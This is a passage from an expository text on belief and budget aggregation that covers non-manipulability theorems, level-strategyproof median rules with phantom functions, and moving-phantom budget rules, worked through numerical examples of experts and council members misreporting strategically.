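The second consequence of non-manipulability is reinforcement monotonicity, which means that if an agent who disagreed with the collective probability of a proposition changes her report to match it, the collective probability stays the same. Suppose the collective probability is 0.3, and an expert changes her report from 0.5 to 0.3. If the collective probability then changed, an expert who believed 0.3 could manipulate it back to 0.3 by reporting 0.5.

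Independence and consensus preservation together imply that if everyone gives an event a probability of 0, so does the group. Consensus preservation requires this when the reports are identical, and independence extends it to reports that differ only about other events. Dietrich and List then apply the theorem of Aczél and Wagner and of McConway, by which the group's probabilities must be a linear pool of the individuals'.

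The reason is that probabilities have to add up. Independence gives each event a formula that turns the list of reports on that event into a collective probability. For each expert, the probability of some flood is the sum of her probabilities for a minor and a major flood, and the same must hold for the group. If all the experts give a major flood 0, then the group does too, so the formulas for "minor flood" and "some flood" must agree. Reversing the roles shows that the formula for "major flood" is the same as well. Call the common formula F. If x is the list of reports on a minor flood and y the list of reports on a major flood, then

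F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y).

Since F takes only values from 0 to 1, it must be a weighted sum of the reports. The weights can't be negative, because a collective probability can't be, and they must add up to 1, because the group is certain of an event when every member is. This argument needs at least three states, so that x and y can vary separately. With only two, coherence requires only that the probabilities of "flood" and "no flood" add up to 1, and the median can satisfy that too.

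The last step is to show that reinforcement monotonicity rules out every linear pool except a dictatorial one. Suppose an expert with a weight of 1/3 reports a probability of 1 for a flood, and everyone else reports 0. The pool is 1/3. If she changes her report to 1/3 to match the pool, the pool falls to 1/9. In general, an expert with weight w who does this changes the pool from w to w², and these are equal only if w is 0 or 1. Every weight must therefore be 0 or 1, and since the weights add up to 1, one expert has all the weight.

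Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, reached a similar result using an actual distance between whole probability functions, which compares the ratios between the probabilities of different states. He considered rules that give the same result whether the experts learn shared evidence before or after their opinions are combined. Under suitable conditions, these rules take a weighted geometric average of the reports and rescale it so that the probabilities sum to 1. With three or more states, no such rule that treats all the experts alike is strategyproof for experts who want to reduce the distance between the result and their own beliefs. An expert with any weight strictly between 0 and 1 can bring the result exactly to her own belief. To do this in the original flood case, the third expert would have to report about 0.95 under an equally weighted geometric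 average, whereas the linear pool would require an impossible report of 1.2.

### Why medians don't work

The median satisfies propositionwise independence and reinforcement monotonicity, so it might seem to be a counterexample to the theorem. It fails because it doesn't always return coherent probabilities. Suppose three experts are each certain of a different state:

| | No flood | Minor flood | Major flood |
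|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The medians add up to 0 when they should add up to 1. If the agency took them literally, it would conclude that none of the three states will happen, though one of them must.

In less extreme cases, the agency could rescale the medians, but this makes manipulation possible again. Suppose the experts believe (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), with the states in the same order as in the table. The medians are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1. Expert 3 thinks 0.2 is too low for a major flood, and reporting more than 0.4 for it won't raise the median. But she can report (0.2, 0, 0.8). The median for a minor flood then drops to 0.2, so the medians add up to 0.9, and rescaling raises the probability of a major flood from 0.2 to about 0.222. The change comes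 from her false report about minor floods, which is why independence is necessary.

### Estimates of connected quantities

*Collective intelligence through aggregation*, also by Dietrich and List, extends the analysis to any judgments whose possible values have an order, including grades and numerical estimates. In its main example, three experts estimate productivity, employment and GDP, and agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

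| | GDP per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

The median estimates for productivity and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate for GDP is 2,900 billion. The average estimates are inconsistent too, since those for productivity and employment imply a GDP of 3,090 billion. Averaging keeps probabilities consistent because the laws that connect them involve sums, which averaging preserves. It doesn't preserve products, and GDP is the product of productivity and employment.

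The definition of manipulation is the same as before, with "issue" in place of "proposition". The paper proves that a non-manipulable rule that accepts every combination of consistent judgments must satisfy versions of independence and reinforcement monotonicity. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The paper also states informally what is both necessary and sufficient, which is independence together with two stronger limits on how the group responds:

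- The group's value stays the same when an individual's value moves closer to it.
- If an individual who agrees with the group changes her value, the group's value doesn't move further in that direction than hers does.

Averaging satisfies the second condition, because changing one report moves the average by only a fraction of that change. It fails the first, because if half the group reports 10 and half reports 20, the average is 15, and it rises when someone changes their report from 10 to 15.

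The second condition makes sense only because moving the group's probability past one's own still counts as moving it toward one's own. Suppose a rule gives the group a probability of 0.4 when an expert reports 0.4, and 0.6 when she reports 0.5. An expert who believed 0.5 could lower the group's probability from 0.6 to 0.4 by reporting 0.4. It would be just as far from hers as before, but she would have moved it in her direction.

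The main impossibility theorem on manipulation applies when some set of more than two answers is inconsistent but would become consistent if any one of them were removed. The three medians of 0 in the flood case are an example, since any two of the states can have a probability of 0 as long as the third has a probability of 1. In such cases, no non-manipulable rule meets all of these conditions:

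- it accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments;
- its output is always consistent;
- it treats all individuals alike;
- when the group is split between two complete sets of judgments, and one camp gets its way, that camp would also get its way if the two camps swapped their judgments.

For probabilities, the 2023 theorem is stronger in one respect because it excludes even rules that give some experts more influence than others, as long as nobody is a dictator. The 2026 theorem assumes more about the rule but also covers problems like the GDP estimates, where the proof about linear pools doesn't apply.

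### Ways around the theorems

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to ask about only one proposition and take the median. Asking about only one proposition rules out most questions that experts have to answer together, such as how likely each of several flood levels is. For ordered outcomes like these, Laraki and Varloot's level-strategyproof rules protect only the probabilities of level events from manipulation, such as the probability that the water stays below a given height.

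A group could also use medians only when its members' opinions are related in a way that keeps the medians consistent. One such condition, from *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, is that for any two people, one gives at least as high a value as the other on every issue. The same person is then in the middle on every issue, so the medians match that person's judgments, which are consistent. This can work for economic estimates, but for probabilities it requires complete agreement. If one expert gives every proposition at least as high a probability as another does, she also gives its negation at least as high a probability. Since the probabilities of a proposition and its negation must add up to 1, both experts have to report the same numbers.

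A weaker condition works better for probabilities. It extends the left-to-right order that makes majority judgments consistent, and requires each proposition's probability to only rise or only fall along that order. The experts who believe (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) meet this condition in the order listed, so the medians are the middle expert's probabilities. But the agency can't count on the condition holding before it sees the reports, and one false report can make it fail. When expert 3 reported (0.2, 0, 0.8), the medians no longer added up to 1.

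### Treating some questions as premises

Dietrich and List also consider taking the median probability only for selected premises and calculating all other probabilities from those. In their climate example, the premises include whether global warming will exceed 1.5 °C by 2050 and whether carbon dioxide emissions will fall by at least half by 2030. If the group treats the premises as probabilistically independent, it can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of any combination. The result is always coherent, and nobody can manipulate the probability of a premise.

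However, these premises are unlikely to be independent, since lower emissions should make high warming less likely. Suppose every panellist gives each premise a probability of 0.5 but gives only 0.1 to both being true. The rule multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and returns 0.25, even though the panellists unanimously chose 0.1. It preserves consensus only when the panellists treat the premises as independent.

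Conclusions also remain open to manipulation. If the economic panel multiplies its median estimates of productivity and employment, its GDP estimate is 2,756 billion euros. Expert 2 believes that GDP will be 3,393 billion. If she reports a productivity of 116,000 euros instead of the 87,000 she believes, the median rises from 106,000 to 116,000 and the panel's GDP estimate rises to 3,016 billion. Her lie brings the panel's GDP estimate closer to her own, even though it moves the productivity estimate further from hers. As with the tenure committee, aggregating premises protects the group only if its members care more about the premises than about the conclusion.

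The choice of premises can affect the result as much as the reports do. If the panel instead treats employment and GDP as premises, it estimates GDP at 2,900 billion and calculates productivity from that. Dietrich and List think the approach is most plausible when basic and derived variables are clearly distinct, and they doubt that this is always the case in systems as interconnected as the economy or the climate.

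### Large groups and unused opportunities

In a large group, the medians may be consistent without any special procedure. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* proves this for experts who are independent, equally reliable and competent on every issue. An expert is competent if they have a better-than-even chance of not overestimating the true value and a better-than-even chance of not underestimating it. As the group grows, the probability that each median equals the true value approaches 1, and true values can't contradict each other. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, since experts often share evidence that can mislead them all. The competence assumption is also demanding for numerical estimates, because both chances can exceed one half only if the expert sometimes gets the value exactly right.

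Even when an opportunity exists, an agent may not take it. She has to know enough about the other reports to recognise it, be able to work out which lie would succeed, and be willing to tell it. If the group deliberates first, she may already have told the others what she thinks, so a different report could damage her reputation. She may also value honest reporting for its own sake.

How much protection this offers depends on the rule. Expert 2 on the economic panel needs to know that raising her productivity estimate will change the median, and that the effect on GDP will be the one she wants. Under averaging, an expert can tell which way to exaggerate just by knowing whether the average is above or below her own belief. The theorem also doesn't establish how far she can move the average. In a group of a hundred, the third flood expert's exaggeration from 0.6 to 1 would raise an equally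 weighted average by only 0.004.

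## Ordered outcomes and manipulation at a threshold

Flood levels have a natural order, from no flood to a major one, and the agency can use that order to make medians work. When three experts were each certain of a different level, the medians for the three levels were 0, 0 and 0. Suppose the agency instead takes the median probability that the flood is no worse than each level:

| | No flood | At most minor | At most major |
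|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agency recovers ordinary probabilities by subtraction. A minor flood gets 1 − 0 = 1, and the other two levels get 0. The result is always coherent, because each expert's numbers never fall from left to right, so their medians never fall either. The misreport that worked against rescaled medians also no longer works. Expert 3 believed (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) but reported (0.2, 0, 0.8) to make a major flood look more likely. Under the new procedure, the agency's answer is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) whether or not she lies.

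Laraki and Varloot worked out which rules of this kind resist manipulation. In one of their examples, the authorities ask scientists to help anticipate the risks from a restless volcano. A regulator can encourage honesty in some forecasts by paying experts according to how accurate they turn out to be. Laraki and Varloot wanted rules for cases where such payments are impossible because the event is far in the future or a bad decision could be catastrophic.

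### Level events and cumulative distributions

A level event is the event that an ordered quantity does not exceed a given threshold. If the severity of an eruption can be low, medium or high, the level events are "at most low", "at most medium" and "at most high", and the last of these is certain. An expert's cumulative distribution P gives her probability for each level event, so P(a) is her probability that the outcome is at most a. Three volcanologists hold these beliefs:

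| | Low | Medium | High | At most low | At most medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expert 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Expert 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

"Medium" is not a level event. Its probability is the difference between the probabilities of two level events.

Comparing cumulative distributions takes account of the order of the outcomes, which comparing separate probabilities ignores. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, give the example of an expert who is certain that an earthquake will have magnitude 3 and would rather the group were certain of magnitude 6 than of magnitude 9. The absolute differences between her probabilities and the group's add up to 2 in both cases. On a scale of whole magnitudes, the absolute differences between the cumulative distributions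 add up to 3 for magnitude 6 and 6 for magnitude 9.

### Why level-strategyproof rules reward honesty

A rule is level-strategyproof if no misreport moves the collective probability of any level event toward the misreporter's own. Let Pᵢ be the cumulative distribution that expert i believes, G the collective one if she reports it honestly, and G′ the collective one if she reports something else while the other reports stay the same. At every threshold a, the rule must satisfy

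G′(a) ≥ G(a) if Pᵢ(a) < G(a), and

G′(a) ≤ G(a) if Pᵢ(a) > G(a).

Dietrich and List imposed the same condition on every proposition, whereas Laraki and Varloot impose it only on level events. It follows that at every threshold

|G′(a) − Pᵢ(a)| ≥ |G(a) − Pᵢ(a)|.

Suppose the expert wants the collective cumulative distribution to be as close as possible to her own, and measures the distance by an L_r norm. On a finite scale this is

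‖G − Pᵢ‖ = (Σ ν(a) |G(a) − Pᵢ(a)|^r)^(1/r),

where the sum runs over all thresholds, ν(a) is the weight of threshold a, and r is any positive number. With r = 1 she adds up the gaps, and a higher r makes large gaps count for more. On a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum. No lie can make any single gap smaller, so no lie can make the total smaller, and she does best by being honest.

The regulator doesn't need to know r or the weights. The argument holds whether an expert cares mostly about the threshold for a high eruption or about all thresholds equally. It also holds if she thinks underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it, because when the group's probability is on one side of her own, a lie can only leave it where it is or move it further from hers on the same side.

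### Phantom functions

Laraki and Varloot prove that a rule that treats all n experts alike is level-strategyproof exactly when it has the form

G(a) = median(P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), f₀(a), …, fₙ(a)).

The functions f₀ ≤ f₁ ≤ … ≤ fₙ are phantom functions. They serve the same purpose as Moulin's phantom voters, but their values can vary with the threshold.

The first step of the proof shows, by the same reasoning Dietrich and List use for propositionwise independence, that the collective probability of a level event depends only on the experts' probabilities of that event. Each threshold therefore has its own rule for combining one probability from each expert, and level-strategyproofness makes that rule strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. Moulin's theorem then implies that the rule is a median with phantoms.

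The rules for different thresholds also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose k experts are certain the eruption will be low and the others are certain it will be high. For both "at most low" and "at most medium", k experts report 1 and the rest report 0, so the median is the phantom value f_k at that threshold. Since a cumulative distribution can't fall as the threshold rises, f_k can't fall either. At the top of the scale fₙ must be 1, because the outcome certainly doesn't exceed the highest level. On a continuous scale, the phantom functions also have to be right-continuous, as cumulative distributions are.

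If the rule may treat experts differently, each set S of experts has its own phantom function f_S, and the formula becomes

G(a) = max over all S of min(f_S(a), the lowest Pᵢ(a) in S).

The members of a set S can raise the collective probability to the lowest number any of them reports, but not above the set's phantom, f_S. A set's phantom is at least as high as those of its subsets. Under a dictatorial rule, f_S is 1 if S includes the dictator and 0 otherwise.

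A regulator could use phantom functions to build in its own opinion. Suppose it starts with the opinion (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), whose cumulative probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8. With three experts, it sets f₀ to 0 and f₃ to 1, so that it adopts any unanimous opinion, and sets f₁ and f₂ to its own cumulative probabilities. It then keeps its own probability for a level event unless the three experts' probabilities are all above it or all below it. The three volcanologists are divided at both thresholds, so the regulator keeps its initial opinion.

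This rule can contradict the experts on a point where they all agree. If they believed (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0, 0.8), all of them would rule out a medium eruption, but the regulator would still give it a probability of 0.3.

### The middlemost and proportional rules

A rule preserves certainty if it assigns probability 0 to every event that all the experts consider impossible. Laraki and Varloot show that a level-strategyproof rule preserves certainty exactly when it preserves unanimous opinions and its phantom functions are constant. The regulator's rule did not preserve certainty because its phantom functions rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between two thresholds where no expert's probability rose.

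With constant phantoms, the designer chooses only n − 1 numbers. The middlemost rule, which Laraki and Varloot call the middlemost-cumulative, takes the plain median at every threshold. With an even number of experts there are two middle reports, so the rule has a lower and an upper version. The proportional rule, or proportional-cumulative, spaces its phantoms evenly, at one third and two thirds for three experts. The table compares both rules with an equally weighted linear pool.

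| | At most low | At most medium | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.3 | 0.633 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.367 |
| Middlemost | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Proportional | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Expert 3 can pull the linear pool toward her own view by reporting (0, 0, 1), which raises its probability of a high eruption from 0.367 to 0.467. The same report changes nothing under the other two rules.

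The middlemost rule returns expert 2's opinion in full because she is in the middle at both thresholds. The rule returns a single expert's opinion whenever the experts are in the same order at every threshold. The result then does not reflect the other experts' opinions, which Laraki and Varloot consider the rule's main drawback. For example, if two experts are certain of a low eruption and the third is certain of a medium one, the middlemost rule gives low a probability of one, while the proportional rule gives low two thirds and medium one third.

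When the experts are in the same order at every threshold, the proportional rule uses a different part of each expert's opinion. Starting from the mild end of the scale, the first third of the probability comes from expert 1, the most optimistic, and all of it goes to low because she puts 0.6 there. The middle third comes from the middle of expert 2's distribution and all of it goes to medium, because her cumulative probability rises from 0.2 to 0.7 over that outcome. The last third comes from expert 3, who puts 0.7 on high, so all of it goes to high. Laraki and Varloot like this feature because each expert contributes the part of her opinion that differs most from the others'.

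The proportional rule is so named because, when every expert is certain of some outcome, it gives each outcome a probability equal to the share of experts who predicted it. No other level-strategyproof rule does this. If k experts are certain of low and the rest are certain of high, the probability of "at most low" must be k/n, but it also equals f_k, so f_k must be k/n. With unequal weights, the phantom of a set of experts is their total weight. For example, if expert 3 counts twice as much as each of the others, the rule counts her report twice, uses phantoms at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

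With only two outcomes, the proportional rule is the evenly spaced median for a single probability. Chambers and colleagues find that when experts in a two-state investment problem exaggerate strategically under a linear pool, they arrive at the same median.

### When every expert thinks an outcome possible

The proportional rule can give a probability of 0 to something every expert considers possible. Suppose expert 2 now believes (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). All three experts give a medium eruption a probability of at least 0.1, but the proportional rule returns (0.333, 0, 0.667). At both thresholds, one expert's cumulative probability is above one third and the other two are below it, so the group's cumulative probability is one third at both. The middlemost rule returns (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

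Laraki and Varloot say that a rule preserves plausibility if the group gives positive probability to every interval of the scale that all the experts give positive probability. A level-strategyproof rule preserves plausibility only if its phantom functions are strictly increasing wherever they are between 0 and 1. But preserving certainty requires constant phantom functions, so a rule that preserves both must have every phantom function constant at 0 or 1.

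If the rule also treats the experts alike, it must pick the report in a fixed position at every threshold, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the highest. On a scale of danger, the lowest cumulative probability is the most cautious choice because it comes from the expert who is most worried about crossing that threshold. For the original three volcanologists, picking the lowest gives expert 3's opinion and picking the highest gives expert 1's. The middlemost rule is the compromise, and it also minimises the experts' total distance from the result if each expert's distance is the sum of the gaps in cumulative probability. In the original example, this total is 1.1 under the middlemost rule and about 1.27 under the proportional rule.

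Laraki and Varloot still prefer the proportional rule. They argue that its failure to preserve plausibility isn't a problem when the decision depends on a level event, because the rule gives a positive probability to any level event that all the experts consider possible. This defence works only for decisions of that kind. A regulator who used the rule to assess a measure that helps only in a medium eruption would wrongly conclude that the measure is useless.

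### Manipulating the probability of "medium"

In the original example, the proportional rule gives each outcome one third. Expert 3 thinks this is too high for a medium eruption, which she gives a probability of only 0.2. Suppose she reports (0.45, 0, 0.55) instead of her real belief, (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

| | At most low | At most medium | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 3's belief | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
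| Group if she is honest | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Group after the lie | 0.45 | 0.667 | 0.45 | 0.217 | 0.333 |

The probability of "medium" falls nearly to her own 0.2. She does this by raising the probability of "at most low", away from her own 0.1, while "at most medium" stays the same. Dietrich and List would count this as manipulation because the group moves toward her belief on one proposition. Laraki and Varloot would not, because neither level event moves toward her belief. The two definitions also disagree under the middlemost rule. If she reports (0.5, 0, 0.5), the rule returns (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which matches her true belief about "medium" exactly.

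The lie leaves her no better off under any L_r norm on cumulative distributions. If she gives the two thresholds equal weight and adds up the gaps, her distance from the group rises from 0.6 to about 0.717.

Expert 3 may still gain from the decision. Suppose the authorities are deciding whether to reinforce roofs against falling ash. The work costs 1 unit and saves 4 in a medium eruption. It saves nothing in a low eruption, when the roofs hold without it, or in a high one, when they collapse despite it. Reinforcement is worthwhile if the probability of a medium eruption is above 0.25. By her estimate, it would lose 0.2 units on average. If she is honest, the group's probability of a medium eruption is 0.333 and the authorities go ahead. If she lies, it is 0.217 and they don't. Her lie prevents what she considers a waste of money, but it gives the authorities a worse estimate of the chance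 of a low eruption.

### Stronger requirements and impossibility

Requiring independence for every event, including "medium", and not only for level events would close this gap, but Laraki and Varloot show that if the same formula has to work for every event, only dictatorial rules are both independent and level-strategyproof. As in Dietrich and List's theorem, independence leaves only linear pools, and only the dictatorial ones resist exaggeration.

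The proportional rule is independent for level events but not for "medium". If expert 3 reported (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) instead of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), every expert's probability for "medium" would stay the same, but the group's would fall from 0.333 to 0.2.

A second impossibility concerns plausibility. The middlemost rule preserves it for intervals, but an event can also consist of separate parts of the scale. Suppose a finer scale has four levels of severity, and three new experts report as follows:

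| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expert B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expert C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Middlemost | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Experts A, B and C give probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 that the eruption will be at level 2 or level 4, but the group gives this event a probability of 0. At the lower thresholds, the median follows A, who thinks level 2 is impossible. At the threshold just below level 4, it follows B and C, who think level 4 is impossible.

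Strong plausibility preservation requires the group to give positive probability to every event, interval or not, that all the experts give positive probability. Laraki and Varloot prove that when the outcomes form a continuous interval, only dictatorial rules satisfy this condition, preserve unanimous opinions and are level-strategyproof. Their proof uses reports much like those in the table, where the group adopts one expert's view on a stretch of the scale that she considers impossible and another expert's view on a stretch that he considers impossible, although each considers the other's stretch possible.

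The third impossibility is that no rule on a continuous scale can preserve unanimous opinions and be both diverse and level-strategyproof. A rule is diverse if the group considers possible everything that at least one expert considers possible. Diversity implies strong plausibility preservation, so only a dictatorial rule could meet all three conditions. But a dictatorial rule isn't diverse, because the group considers possible only what the dictator does. A linear pool with positive weights is diverse but not level-strategyproof.

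Preserving plausibility for intervals conflicts even with a much weaker kind of diversity, which only requires the rule to give some probability to each expert's prediction when all of them are certain. The proportional rule meets this requirement, but Laraki and Varloot prove that with three or more experts, no level-strategyproof rule can both meet it and preserve plausibility for intervals. The phantoms would have to increase strictly as experts join a set, which they can't do if 0 and 1 are the only values available.

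### Decisions that depend on crossing a threshold

Laraki and Varloot chose level events because a regulator may act when the probability of crossing some threshold, such as that for a major natural hazard, is high enough. The experts then care about that probability too. A level-strategyproof rule protects it from manipulation even if nobody knows in advance which threshold will matter.

Chambers and colleagues cite the conference version of *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (Varloot and Laraki, 2022) as an example of the closeness-based approach. They are right that the definition of level-strategyproofness involves neither a decision nor preferences, but for one family of decisions it is equivalent to a decision-based definition.

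Suppose the authorities evacuate when the collective probability of a high eruption is at least c, and an expert agrees that c is the right cut-off. If the authorities don't evacuate when she would, her probability is at least c and the group's is below it. To change the decision, she would have to raise the group's probability toward her own, and under a level-strategyproof rule she can't do that by lying. If they evacuate when she wouldn't, she would have to lower the group's probability toward her own, which she also can't do by lying.

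Conversely, if an expert can move the group's probability of a level event toward her own by lying, then at some cut-off just past the honest value, on the side of her own belief, the lie changes the decision to the one she prefers. A rule is therefore level-strategyproof exactly when no expert who accepts the regulator's cut-off can gain by lying, whatever the cut-off and whichever level of severity it applies to. For example, under the linear pool, the probability of a high eruption is 0.367 with honest reports, but expert 3 can raise it to 0.467 by exaggerating her report to (0, 0, 1), so a cut-off of 0.4 gives her a reason to lie.

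The equivalence no longer holds when the decision depends on more than one level event, as many ordinary cost-benefit decisions do. Suppose a low eruption does no damage, a medium one does 1 unit and a high one does 2 units. A barrier would prevent all the damage and costs 1.1. Expert 2 now believes (0, 0.8, 0.2), so she expects damage of 1.2 and wants the barrier. If every expert reports honestly, the proportional rule still gives each outcome a probability of one third. The expected damage is then 1, and the authorities don't build. If she reports (0, 0.5, 0.5) instead, the rule returns (0.333, 0.167, 0.5), the expected damage rises to about 1.17, and they build. She gets the decision she wants by moving the probability of a high eruption from 0.333 to 0.5, further from her own belief of 0.2.

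Experts may also disagree about the cut-off, and Laraki and Varloot treat choosing it as a separate problem. In their referendum example, voters report how likely they think it is that a reform is the right decision, and the reform passes if the collective probability exceeds a cut-off. Society could choose the cut-off by maximising expected utility, leave it to a committee, or take the median of the cut-offs that reflect each person's attitude to risk.

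This last proposal assumes that people's cut-offs differ, which gives some of them a reason to misstate their beliefs. Suppose the authorities evacuate at a probability of 0.5, but the first volcanologist would evacuate at 0.05. She puts the probability of a high eruption at only 0.1, while the middlemost rule puts the group's probability at 0.3. She thinks the group overestimates the danger, but she still wants an evacuation. If she reports (0, 0, 1), the group's probability rises to 0.7, and the authorities evacuate. Under the proportional rule, the same lie raises it from 0.333 to 0.667. Like the hotel owner, she wants the group to believe something she doesn't believe herself, so level-strategyproofness doesn't stop her from lying. The same is true of drug advisers with conflicts of interest.

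A decision may also depend on comparing two collective judgments. In majority judgment, a voting method, voters grade every candidate, and the one with the highest median grade wins. Laraki and Varloot extend the method so that voters can submit a probability distribution over the grades, which the proportional rule then combines for each candidate. They prove that this gives partial protection against manipulation. If candidate A's collective median grade is above B's, a voter whose distribution puts B ahead of A cannot both raise B's grade and lower A's. They expect that a typical supporter of B can do neither, because she grades B higher than the group does and A lower.

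A voter can sometimes change the winner by changing one grade. Suppose three voters are certain of their grades, on a scale from 0 to 9. They give A grades of 2, 5 and 6, and B grades of 3, 4 and 8, so A wins with a median of 5 to B's 4. The first voter, who gave A a 2 and B a 3, prefers B. If she raises her grade for B to 9, B's median rises to 8 and B wins. She gets the winner she wanted, even though the group's grade for B is now further from the 3 she thinks B deserves.

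## How the choice of distance changes the verdict

Under a level-strategyproof rule, an expert can't bring the group's opinion closer to her own by lying if she measures closeness in cumulative probabilities, but she sometimes can if she compares the two opinions outcome by outcome. Whether a lie counts as manipulation under a distance-based definition can therefore depend on which distance the modeller chooses.

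The simplest outcome-by-outcome measure is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences:

‖p − q‖₁ = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₘ − qₘ|

The L1 distance between two opinions is 0 when they are identical and 2 when no outcome has positive probability under both. An agent has L1 preferences if she always prefers the result with the smaller L1 distance from her own opinion.

### Dividing a budget

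Most research on L1 preferences is about budgets. Shares of a budget are non-negative and add up to 1, just as probabilities do, so a rule for combining budget proposals also works for combining beliefs. Suppose three council members want to divide a budget as follows:

| | Parks | Roads | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Member 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
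| Average | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0.4 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Averaging rewards exaggeration here too. Member 3's L1 distance from the average falls from 0.8 to 0.667 if she asks for the whole budget to go to schools. The medians can't serve as a budget because they add up to 1.1 rather than 1.

One solution is to choose the division with the smallest total L1 distance from the members' proposals. Goel and colleagues showed that a rule of this kind can be strategyproof for L1 preferences and Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other division would be better for some members and worse for none. In the example, several divisions achieve the smallest possible total of 1.8, including 0.5 for parks, 0.1 for roads and 0.4 for schools, so the rule also needs a way to break ties.

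Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, found a large family of strategyproof rules that includes a version of this one. They called them moving-phantom rules. A moving-phantom rule for n members works like this:

1. Each project gets the same n + 1 phantoms, which all start at 0.
2. The phantoms move up toward 1 on a schedule fixed in advance.
3. At every moment, each project's provisional share is the median of the members' reports and the phantoms.
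4. The phantoms stop when the provisional shares add up to 1.

The provisional shares start at 0 and rise continuously, so their total must reach 1 at some point. Independent Markets, one rule from the family, keeps the phantoms evenly spaced. With three members, they are at 0, t, 2t and 3t, each capped at 1. The table shows what happens in the example as t increases.

| t | Phantoms | Parks | Roads | Schools | Total |
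|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The phantoms stop at t = 0.2, and the council spends 0.4 on parks, 0.2 on roads and 0.4 on schools. If member 3 asks to spend everything on schools, the result stays the same.

### Why lying doesn't reduce the L1 distance

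The proof that moving-phantom rules are strategyproof splits the effect of a lie into two steps. Suppose member 1 reports (0.9, 0.1, 0) instead of (0.7, 0.3, 0).

First, if the phantoms stay where they were, each project's share is an ordinary median, so a lie can only leave it unchanged or move it away from what the liar wants. Here the share for roads falls from 0.2 to 0.1, although member 1 wants 0.3, so her L1 distance rises by 0.1.

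The shares now add up to 0.9, so the phantoms move up until the total is 1 again. This raises the share for parks from 0.4 to 0.5, closer to the 0.7 she wants, and her distance falls by 0.1. The second step can never gain her more than she lost in the first. If the first step moved the shares by a combined amount D, the total is off by at most D. The phantoms all move in the same direction to correct it, so they change the shares by a combined amount of at most D.

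Member 1's distance is 0.8 whether or not she lies. This tie depends on her caring equally about every project. If she cared even slightly more about parks than about roads, she would gain by lying. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis et al., 2022) points out that moving-phantom rules are generally not strategyproof for single-peaked preferences other than L1. Dietrich and List's definition counts member 1's lie as manipulation whatever she cares about, because the lie moves one share toward her own.

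L1 preferences are a very narrow class because, as Laraki and Varloot note, an agent's ideal division determines her whole ranking of the alternatives. They also cite earlier results that only dictatorial rules are strategyproof for some much broader classes, such as all convex preferences, under which a mixture of two results is never worse than the less attractive of the two.

### The limits of L1-strategyproof rules

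Independent Markets is proportional in the same sense as the proportional rule for ordered outcomes. If two members want only parks and one wants only schools, it gives parks two thirds and schools one third. The rule that minimises total distance would give everything to parks.

But Independent Markets isn't Pareto-efficient. It gave the council (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Members 1 and 3 would have been just as close to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and member 2's distance would have fallen from 0.4 to 0.2. Freeman and colleagues had shown that no moving-phantom rule is both proportional and Pareto-efficient. In 2024, Brandt and colleagues extended this to all strategyproof rules for L1 preferences that work for any number of members and projects.

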